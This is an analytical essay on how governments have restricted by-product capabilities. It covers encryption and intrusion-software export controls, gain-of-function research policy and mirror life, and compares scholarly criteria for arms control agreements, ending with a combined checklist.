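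The NSA wanted a law to limit publication, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration supported one, according to The Encryption Compendium. The agency settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that this system had failed. Inman later said that he should have worried less about damage to interception and should have asked how soon the researchers could make their systems available (Stanford article, quoted in Sean (2015), *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*).

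### How a control list works

The government had more power over exports. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on their sales to communist countries through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. It kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Any member could veto another's request for an exception. The system relied on each government to police its own firms, and in the early 1980s a Japanese company used false papers to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

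CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Its members agree by consensus on the lists of controlled goods and technologies, but each decides alone whether to approve a sale.

Each entry on a control list describes an item by its technical features. Exporters check their products against the list and apply to their own government for a licence if a product matches an entry. Officials then consider the destination, the buyer and the stated use. Exporters can normally ship unlisted products without a licence, but many countries require one if the exporter knows that the buyer wants the product for certain weapons. Governments later used the same kind of list to control exports of AI chips.

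A good entry needs a feature that officials can check. For encryption they used the length of the key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion keys, or 65,536 times as many

In the early 1990s the United States classed most encryption as a munition but let companies export some mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which the NSA could presumably break by trying every possible key. The limit became outdated, as the speed limits on German aircraft had in the 1920s. In January 1997 a graduate student with about 250 ordinary computers broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

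### Source code in court

Cryptographers write their methods as source code, which another scientist can read and a computer can run after automatic translation. American officials struggled to decide whether to treat it as text or as a working program. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but refused to allow the export of a floppy disk with the same code. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had also applied the export limits on technical data to open scientific meetings in the United States, because a foreigner in the audience might take the information home.

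Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Snuffle turned a hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, into a cipher. Export rules restricted ciphers but not hash functions. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. Courts could rarely review licensing decisions, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains, so he had to rely on his constitutional right to free speech.

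A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech. That December, President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein challenged the new rules too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him on 6 May 1999. Judge Fletcher held that the rules required scientists to get a licence before they published, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards for applicants.

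The victory is often overstated. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened the rules before that hearing, and the court returned the case to the district judge in April 2000. Bernstein's challenge to the looser rules ended in 2003 without a ruling in his favour. A different appeals court held in April 2000 that the constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

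### Why the encryption rules gave way

In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code online if they told officials where it was.

Commerce was probably the main reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software firms complained that foreign customers would not buy products with deliberately weak keys. The complaint was hard to dismiss because foreign alternatives existed. A George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, and in October 2000 the United States itself chose a Belgian design as its new standard cipher. The speech cases also created a risk that a court would strike down the controls altogether, which officials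 could avoid by relaxing them first.

The controls helped keep encryption weak or absent in many ordinary products abroad throughout the 1990s, which must have made the NSA's work easier. They also made Western users less secure, and for longer than anyone intended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some modern browsers and websites to use the weak "export-grade" keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

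### Intrusion software

Wassenaar members agreed on further software-related controls in December 2013. Researchers had found European-made surveillance programs on the devices of dissidents in Bahrain and other countries, and Britain and France wanted exports of such programs to require licences. The members defined "intrusion software" broadly as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections to take data or make the device run an outsider's instructions. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate this software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

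Security researchers objected that the last item described their daily work. To prove a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the company that must repair it. If the company or a colleague was abroad, the researcher might need a licence, while attackers would ignore the rule. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, mostly critical, and withdrew the draft. The US government then went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

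In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the software entry to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. These changes restored much of what defenders needed, but the exemption depends on why the knowledge is exchanged. An exporter could call a sale "vulnerability disclosure", and officials would have to find out whether that was true.

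### Asilomar

Biologists at first restricted their own research. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the experiments might make a harmless laboratory bacterium dangerous. About 140 scientists, including several from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. These included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

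The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that followed this plan. Following them is a condition of funding (NIH, 2026), so a company that takes no federal money can ignore them. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience showed that most of the work was safe. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that also covers natural pathogens and other biohazards.

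Asilomar succeeded partly because scientists had to give up little. The pause in research lasted months, the scientists expected to resume, and the field was small enough for most of its leaders to meet in one room. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet government was building its secret weapons programme at the time, and the Asilomar agreement did nothing to hinder it.

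### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made mousepox, a virus that does not infect people, deadlier to mice. They had altered it to make mice infertile, as a way to control mouse plagues, but it killed mice that were naturally resistant to the disease and even many that had been vaccinated. Other scientists worried that somebody might alter smallpox, a related virus, in a similar way.

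Reviewers of the original mousepox proposal would have had little reason to refuse a grant for pest control, and a ban on hostile purposes would not have applied. The case therefore drew attention to the period between an experiment and its publication, when scientists know the result but the public does not.

By 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Wild H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations in wild viruses to watch for.

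In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish two flu papers, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, without the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such research, which they extended to a year. But nobody had a system for giving the full papers only to those who needed them, such as health officials in countries with infected poultry. American export rules exempted basic research only if its results were open to all, so restricted distribution might have needed licences. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March 2012 the advisory board approved revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared in full within months.

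The Dutch government instead used export controls, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but a higher court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015. Export licensing can thus serve as review before publication, although European rules, like American ones, are meant to exempt basic research.

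### From a pause in funding to a ban

After accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding in October 2014 for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. NIH told about twenty existing projects to stop and later let roughly half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when a system of special reviews replaced it, though few projects ever went through these reviews.

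On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause, one day before a stricter review policy from 2024 was due to take effect. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) promised a replacement policy within 120 days. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend others. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them concerning tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, a patients' advocacy organisation. An NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. According to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's infectious disease staff and its leadership disagreed about which projects the order covered, and the leadership overruled the staff's shorter list.

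The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. A project falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

- it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or the return of an extinct pathogen
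- it could have "significant negative societal consequences", for instance by overloading hospitals or damaging farm trade.

The seven outcomes closely follow those in a 2012 American policy, which applied them to 15 listed pathogens and toxins and required only extra oversight. The new policy has no such list, so it can cover pathogens that nobody anticipated, but it leaves more to judgement.

Researchers must state in writing whether the ban covers their work. If it might, a new review body must confirm that it does not before an agency can fund the work. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. Researchers who discover that they have done banned work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, is exempt unless it involves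 a foreign country or institution on a list of concern.

Agencies had until mid-November to publish instructions. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still described the policy as one to watch and said the flagged projects were paused. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says they will stay paused until the instructions and the review body are in place. Some work has therefore been on hold since mid-2025 without a final decision on whether it is dangerous.

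### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would take the opposite form. Two of the signatories write in Think Global Health that scientists might build one in 10 to 30 years, and that it could resist many of the immune defences of people and other organisms. If natural predators could not digest it either, it might spread without limit.

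Common Dreams reports that one signatory, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and had already changed course. The group did not ask scientists to give up mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs, so scientists lose little by complying. The American policy of July 2026 turned part of the appeal into a funding rule by classing the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

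Mirror life is the strongest case so far for acting early, because no industry depends on it and its expected benefits can be achieved in safer ways. The people who warned against the work also could have gained from it. But the claim of danger is based on reasoning about an organism that does not exist, and testing that claim fully would require building one.

### Whom the restrictions reach

| Tool | Whom it binds | Effect abroad | Main gap |
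|---|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Institutions that take the money | Foreign partners, while they want the grant | Private and foreign-funded work |
| Review before publication | Authors who agree to it or whose contracts require it | Only through journals and joint projects | Papers posted online without review |
| Export licences | Exporters in the country that issues them | Buyers lose supplies, and allies may apply the same list | Suppliers outside the group, and open publications |
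| Voluntary restraint | Nobody, legally | Foreign scientists who agree | Anyone who disagrees or works in secret |

None of the four measures stops a foreign government from researching a capability itself. Export licences put the most pressure on such a government, provided it needs foreign equipment and the main suppliers agree on the restrictions. Funding conditions are weaker, even with a willing partner. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* notes that after the pandemic the Wuhan Institute of Virology refused to hand over records of work that NIH had helped pay for. The United States could stop future payments but could not compel the institute to release the records.

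The July 2026 policy states that new legislation would be needed to stop private gain-of-function work in the United States, and it asks institutions without federal funding to follow the rules voluntarily.

### The cost to defence and medicine

Critics argue that limits on research hinder the people who defend against a threat more than those who might cause it. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, and research on how it resists drugs can easily fall within a definition that mentions resistance to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote in July 2025 that the suspensions hampered work on treatments and diagnostic tests, although the projects already faced close scrutiny. It repeated the objection in 2026, and an ASM officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should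 instead spend more on safe facilities and training. Microbiologists have an interest in keeping their grants, but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

Supporters of limits reply that a single accident could outweigh decades of useful findings. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory making contagious forms of dangerous flu would start a pandemic at up to 0.1% for each year of work. They thought that such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people:

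0.001 × 2 million = 2,000 expected deaths a year

0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million expected deaths a year

Fouchier answered that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident records from ordinary laboratories, and that with his precautions a pandemic would start less than once in billions of years. The estimates are too far apart to settle the question. Still, even a risk far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would be hard to justify for a few flu experiments that mainly produce a forecast about wild viruses.

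That argument supports a narrow limit on work meant to make a likely pandemic virus more contagious, but not suspending tuberculosis grants because their descriptions contain a suspect phrase. Governments can also control a material needed for misuse and leave the research alone. Harvard Medical School reports that from July 2027 federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Such screening places little burden on a tuberculosis laboratory, and it can catch a dangerous order without anyone predicting what an experiment will find.

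## The criteria scholars drew from the record

Governments had tried all of these restrictions before anyone systematically compared the results. Political scientists have since asked why states agree to limit some military capabilities and not others. Most study all kinds of weapons together, so by-product capabilities are just one group of cases in their work.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

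Two rivals could save the expense of an arms race by agreeing in advance on whatever settlement it would lead to anyway, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Since a government can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why governments so often refuse.

Their answer is the disclosure problem, because a rival could use what its inspectors learn in a war. A workable agreement has to fit between two limits:

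lowest chance of detection that deters cheating ≤ chance of detection under the agreement ≤ highest chance of detection that the inspected state can safely allow

Sometimes a rival's spies and satellites are enough to reach the lower limit, so the agreement needs no inspectors and the upper limit does not matter. British naval officials thought this was true of battleships, because the Admiralty would soon hear if a foreign yard began building one. Otherwise, the rivals need inspections and can agree only if the upper limit is at least as high as the lower one.

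The lower limit depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In simplified form, the condition in Coe and Vaynman's model is that a state will comply if

[s + d × (1 − s)] × L ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before the next check, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, c is what the attempt costs, and L is the most the cheater can lose if the agreement collapses.

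Suppose that G is 30, c is 1, L is 8 and s is 20%. The right-hand side is then 5, so d must be at least 53%. If a faster method of production raises s to 25%, the right-hand side becomes 6.5 and d must be at least 75%.

The upper limit depends on what else the inspectors see. The more they learn, the better their own government would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement. Suppose it reaches that point when inspections give a 60% chance of detection. The rivals can then reach an agreement on the slower weapon if the chance of detection is between 53% and 60%. The faster weapon requires at least 75%, which exceeds the limit, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

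When a weapon can draw on a civilian industry, a country that breaks an arms control agreement can build up its forces faster, so inspectors need to learn more to verify compliance. The industry also makes cheating harder to detect, so inspectors have to look more closely to learn that much.

The model also implies that rivals could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections were frequent enough and revealed only whether a state was complying. The main obstacle in the model is therefore that inspections can reveal other secrets.

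### Where the two limits collided

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003, when Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors even though, as investigators later found, it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The agency that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

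Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between inspection and security. That seems too confident. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and a clean inspection report might not have changed it. But the case shows that a government with no banned weapons can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

For a similar reason, Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s that might have helped to limit armies and air forces. The Admiralty reported that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while foreigners did not know it. The government also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if inspectors saw what the navy's minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

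Governments can use secrecy as an excuse for refusing an agreement they dislike. The best evidence that the worry was real comes from documents that officials never expected to publish. In a secret 1951 estimate, the CIA advised that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets, and it therefore recommended some limits on inspectors.

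Engineers can sometimes raise the upper limit. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any site connected with intermediate-range missiles at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials realized they could not accept the plan either, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that officials called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

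One difficulty was that a Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's canister. This let inspectors recognise a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide disorder in the armed forces. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987.

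A footnote in the article mentions another solution, which is to restrict civilian industry as well so that cheating becomes visible. Between the wars, the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any lorry factory would then have been a violation, and nobody would have needed to inspect it to find out whom the lorries were for. The American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority followed similar reasoning, though it kept the industry. Coe and Vaynman leave such bargains out of their model and note only that a ban will fail if the technology is worth too much to civilians, as is usually the case with by-product capabilities.

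### Six attributes of a technology

In a later article, Vaynman and Volpe ask which features of a technology make these problems worse. They judge distinguishability by four attributes and integration by two.

| Attribute | Fewer problems for arms control | More problems |
|---|---|---|
| *Distinguishability* | | |
| Physical characteristics | The military version is large or looks different | It is small or identical to the civilian one |
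| Development pathways | Engineers use separate designs and equipment | They use the same ones |
| Deployment patterns | Armed forces keep or use it in distinctive ways | Military and civilian users behave alike |
| Conversion speed | Slow | Fast |
| *Integration* | | |
| Range of uses | Few | Many |
| Marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) | High | Low |

The attributes can support different conclusions about distinguishability. An airliner and a troop transport, for example, may share an airframe but fly from different airfields. Vaynman and Volpe judge which attributes matter most for each technology, rather than giving them fixed weights, and then rate the technology's distinguishability as high or low.

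Scholars rate a technology's integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. For example, armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little except setting off avalanches safely. Cost matters because cheap technology spreads. If a device is found in thousands of factories and bases, inspectors have a reason to visit all of them, where they will also see things unrelated to the device.

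In their scheme, Vaynman and Volpe consider a technology's civilian origin only for its effect on cost. They note that commercial inventions tend to be cheaper than military ones because firms compete on price. Otherwise, they treat a weapon that came out of civilian industry the same as a civilian product that came out of a weapons programme.

This is reasonable for inspection, because knowing which of two rockets was developed first doesn't help an inspector tell them apart. Origin may matter more for the politics of an agreement. When a capability comes from a commercial industry, private companies usually own it, and they and their customers will resist a ban.

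### Four predictions and 29 episodes

Combining the two ratings gives four kinds of technology, each with a predicted outcome. Vaynman and Volpe tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They split a technology into separate episodes if its ratings changed over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they judged how well the history of negotiations fitted the theory.

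| Technology | Predicted outcome | Episodes | Authors' rating of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects, with few problems over checking | 2 | 2 strong |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow activity | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreement possible through national intelligence or restricted inspection | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
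| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

The ratings are 23 strong, one moderate and five neutral. A neutral rating means something else could explain the outcome just as well, as when the victors of a war impose limits on the loser. The moderate case is the Biological Weapons Convention, which exists even though the theory puts modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the convention still partly fits the theory because it has no inspectors.

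A technology can move from one group to another. Vaynman and Volpe think military drones were easy to distinguish from civilian ones until about 2006, and that cheap commercial drones then made them harder to identify. An agreement may therefore be practical only for a limited time. The article follows two technologies that changed groups, one becoming easier to control and the other harder.

### Missiles and space launchers

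A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used much the same rockets for both. American reconnaissance satellites had already found its main space launch sites, but according to a 1962 intelligence estimate, the military and space programmes shared launching facilities as well as boosters.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. To check compliance, American officials wanted inspectors at space launch sites as well as missile bases. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

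Over the next few years, space rockets and military missiles became less alike. Space agencies wanted larger rockets for heavier payloads, kept using liquid fuel and launched from well-known sites above ground. The armed forces put their missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack and stay ready to fire. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell the programmes apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers signed their first agreement limiting long-range missile launchers in 1972.

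In an earlier appendix, Coe and Vaynman had instead credited the agreement to better satellites. They pointed out that satellites could photograph silos but not the missiles inside, so negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate stressed changes in the Soviet rockets and launch sites, not improvements in American cameras.

The two explanations are compatible, since photographs of silos are useful only if a country can take them and if silos hold nothing but missiles. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead in missiles, so the Soviet Union had a good reason to refuse it whatever the inspections involved. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. The case therefore supports the theory but cannot show how much of the change was due to distinguishability.

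### Anti-satellite weapons

Spacecraft changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s they were few, did simple jobs and looked different depending on their purpose. American officials thought it would be extremely difficult for the Soviet Union to hide bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit and relies on national intelligence to detect violations there.

By the late 1970s, both superpowers had spacecraft that could approach and dock with others. In 1982 the CIA warned that a planned Soviet space station could serve as cover for research on weapons against satellites and submarines. Armed forces had also begun to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, while companies used them for communications and shipping. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, military uses of space technology had become harder to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology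 had become more integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. The first talks stalled partly over the space shuttle and partly over American fears that Soviet satellites might hide weapons. A 1984 Reagan administration report to Congress gave both reasons the theory predicts. It stated that nobody could verify a full ban because craft built for other missions could attack satellites, and that inspecting those craft would create "an unacceptable risk" of disclosing information.

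Many historians blame the failure on the collapse of relations after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the talks had stalled before then, and that the same governments had signed a missile treaty that June. This comparison is their best evidence because it involves two technologies but the same governments in the same year.

The evidence from the 1980s is weaker. The Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile and wanted to put missile defences in space, so it had reasons to dislike a ban even if it could have verified one. Officials writing a public report to a sceptical Congress would also emphasise their most respectable objection.

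### How far to trust the test

None of the 29 episodes counts against the theory, which is unusual, but this depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They both rated the technologies and judged whether the outcomes fitted the theory, and other scholars might have done either differently. They published their rules and case histories, so others can at least check the judgements.

Some predictions are also easy to satisfy. More than half of the strong ratings come from weapons that are easy to distinguish and have many uses. An agreement on these weapons counts as support if states relied on national intelligence or allowed limited inspections, so few agreements would fail the test.

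The dead zone is a bolder prediction, but only five episodes fall into it. In one, states did reach an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Another is motor vehicles, for which the paper lists no agreement and, unlike for drones and spacecraft, no attempt to reach one. If nobody tried to limit motor vehicles, their absence from treaties is little evidence of how difficult a limit would have been. That leaves cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft, a small set of failures on which to base the paper's expectation that AI will also fall into the dead zone.

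The ratings for chemical and biological weapons are a more serious difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, rating both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to distinguish. Yet they put chemistry among the technologies that states can control by intrusive inspection, and biotechnology in the dead zone. This matches what happened, since only the chemical treaty has inspectors. But the published scores do not explain why the two technologies belong in different groups, so the theory does not account for the difference between the treaties.

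Aircraft raise a similar problem. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020, because designers of combat aircraft wanted speed and agility while airlines wanted range and comfort. The diplomats who tried to limit bombers between the wars often thought otherwise, and Coe and Vaynman cite officials who doubted that anyone could say where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. The appendix also omits the failed talks of that period from its list of outcomes for aircraft.

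Changing this rating might make the theory fit the case better. If aircraft were hard to distinguish in 1932, they belonged in the dead zone, and the theory would predict the failure of the Geneva talks. But a negotiator in 1932 would not have had much use for a theory that can explain the talks only after somebody changes a rating.

### What the test leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe exclude anything that cannot be a weapon or carry one. This rules out components such as computer chips, general aids such as electricity and satellite navigation, communications and codes, and manufacturing machines. They explain that most of these would score as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that states have never seriously considered limiting them. Including them would have added many easy successes for the theory.

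That decision was fair in one respect, but the claim about states is too broad. Western governments agreed for decades to restrict sales of advanced machine tools, computers and encryption to their rivals. Vaynman and Volpe themselves count export agreements as arms control when they cover missiles or nuclear equipment. Such agreements are possible in the dead zone because friendly suppliers only have to agree on whom not to supply and don't need to inspect one another's armies. The theory is therefore more convincing about limits rivals place on themselves than about limits suppliers jointly place on others.

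The theory also holds politics constant to isolate the effect of technology, though Vaynman and Volpe accept that other things matter. They suggest that the balance of power and domestic politics may matter most when the technology creates few difficulties. But politics can reverse an outcome while the technology stays the same. Iran accepted close monitoring of its centrifuges in 2015 and later ended it, although nobody had found a new way to disguise a centrifuge.

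Sceptics give politics a much larger role. NIPP (2026), from an American think tank critical of arms control, follows the strategist Colin Gray in arguing that hostile governments will not give up capabilities they consider essential to their goals. On this view, states agree to limit a weapon only when they do not much want it. This is a useful warning about treaties between enemies, but it does not easily explain why the superpowers destroyed a whole class of new and expensive missiles after 1987.

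Vaynman's latest book examines the politics of agreements between rivals. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make such agreements possible. Gorbachev's rise to power would be an example. If this is right, negotiators should prepare workable inspection schemes in advance, because the political opportunity may be short.

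### Military value and horror

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, analysts at American think tanks, brought governments' motives back into the analysis. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they examined past attempts to restrict weapons and divided the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility.

An arms control agreement is desirable if governments think the harm of their enemies having a weapon outweighs its military value. The weapon may cause cruel injuries, kill civilians indiscriminately or threaten the social or political order. Lamberth and Scharre call this kind of harm the weapon's perceived horribleness. In 1995, for instance, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army relied on them, and deliberately blinding soldiers seemed repellent.

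In 1936 the naval powers confirmed that a submarine must put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. The rule was humane, but it required submarines to surface and give up the surprise they depended on. Germany and the United States both abandoned it in the Second World War.

The feasibility of arms control depends on whether states can draw a clear line, obey it, check that others obey it, and bring in every country whose participation is needed. A complete ban is usually clearer than a partial one. If a rule forbids bombing only some targets, states can easily break it by accident and then struggle to restore it. In 1940, Britain and Germany were both trying to avoid bombing each other's capitals. Then German aircraft bombed London in August, probably by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin the next night.

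Perceptions of value and horror are hard to measure. Historians can infer from a government's decision to give up a weapon that it never valued the weapon highly, but using that low value to explain the decision is then circular. Perceptions of horror can also change when campaigners draw attention to a weapon's effects.

Public revulsion is also of limited use in controlling by-product capabilities. People are horrified by what a weapon does to its victims, not by a fermenter or a dye vat. Revulsion can support a ban on using poison gas, but it offers little help in deciding which chemical factories to inspect.

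### How governable is the technology?

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical and biological weapons, started with civilian technology. His edited book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* was published in 2012, the year after he died. Its contributors studied emerging methods in biology and chemistry, asking how dangerous the misuse of each could be and whether governments could do anything about it.

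Tucker judged the danger by how easily people can obtain the technology, how much skill they need to misuse it, how much harm it could do and how soon. If the danger was serious enough, he then assessed what he called governability, using five features:

- Embodiment is whether the technology consists of equipment, information or a mixture. Officials can license a machine or stop it at a border, but a published method needs no shipment.
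- Maturity is how far the technology has moved from basic research towards ordinary commercial use.
- Convergence is how many different fields it combines. A method that draws on biology, chemistry and computing may fall under several sets of rules, or none.
- Rate of advance is how quickly it improves. Fast progress makes fixed limits obsolete, as aircraft makers and cryptographers both found.
- International diffusion is how many countries have it. If suppliers in one country can easily replace those in another, controls need wide agreement.

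Embodiment matters because governments can control physical goods even after the information needed to make them is public. They cannot recall the published genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, for example, but they can still control the supply of the physical DNA through the screening of orders.

Maturity is harder to interpret because it can both help and hinder arms control. Officials can influence a young technology before an industry depends on it, but at that stage they know little about what it will do. By the time they understand the risk, many people may have a stake in it.

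Tucker's scheme covers licences, professional codes and voluntary guidelines as well as treaties, so a technology may be governable in his sense but still unsuitable for an agreement between rivals. For example, a government can inspect laboratories at home under its own laws without being able to check what another government does in secret.

### A combined checklist

The criteria fit together fairly well because each set covers something the others neglect. The checklist below combines the sets and adds the burden on civilian research and industry, which is not a main criterion in any of them. The answers do not add up to a score, because one very bad answer can defeat an otherwise promising agreement, and an export agreement among friendly suppliers needs fewer good answers than a treaty between enemies.

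| Question | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much military value do governments see in the capability? | Little, or less than the danger of rivals having it | A decisive advantage | Lamberth and Scharre |
| Do its effects cause horror or fear of instability? | Yes, among those who would have to give it up | No, or only among likely victims | Lamberth and Scharre |
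| Can negotiators draw a clear line? | A complete ban or a visible threshold | Many exceptions or disputed terms | Lamberth and Scharre |
| How many states must take part? | A few | Many, including rivals | Lamberth and Scharre, Tucker |
| Can observers tell military from civilian work? | The two look different or happen in different places | They use the same equipment and sites | Vaynman and Volpe |
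| How long does conversion take? | Long enough for others to notice and respond | Less time than that | Vaynman and Volpe |
| What else would inspectors see? | Little outside the limited activity | Other weapons or valuable trade secrets | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Can any level of inspection deter cheating safely? | Yes, or national intelligence is enough | No | Coe and Vaynman |
| Does the capability depend on something physical? | A scarce material or special equipment | Published knowledge or easily copied software | Tucker |
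| How fast is it changing? | Slowly enough for the rules to keep up | Faster than governments can revise them | Tucker |
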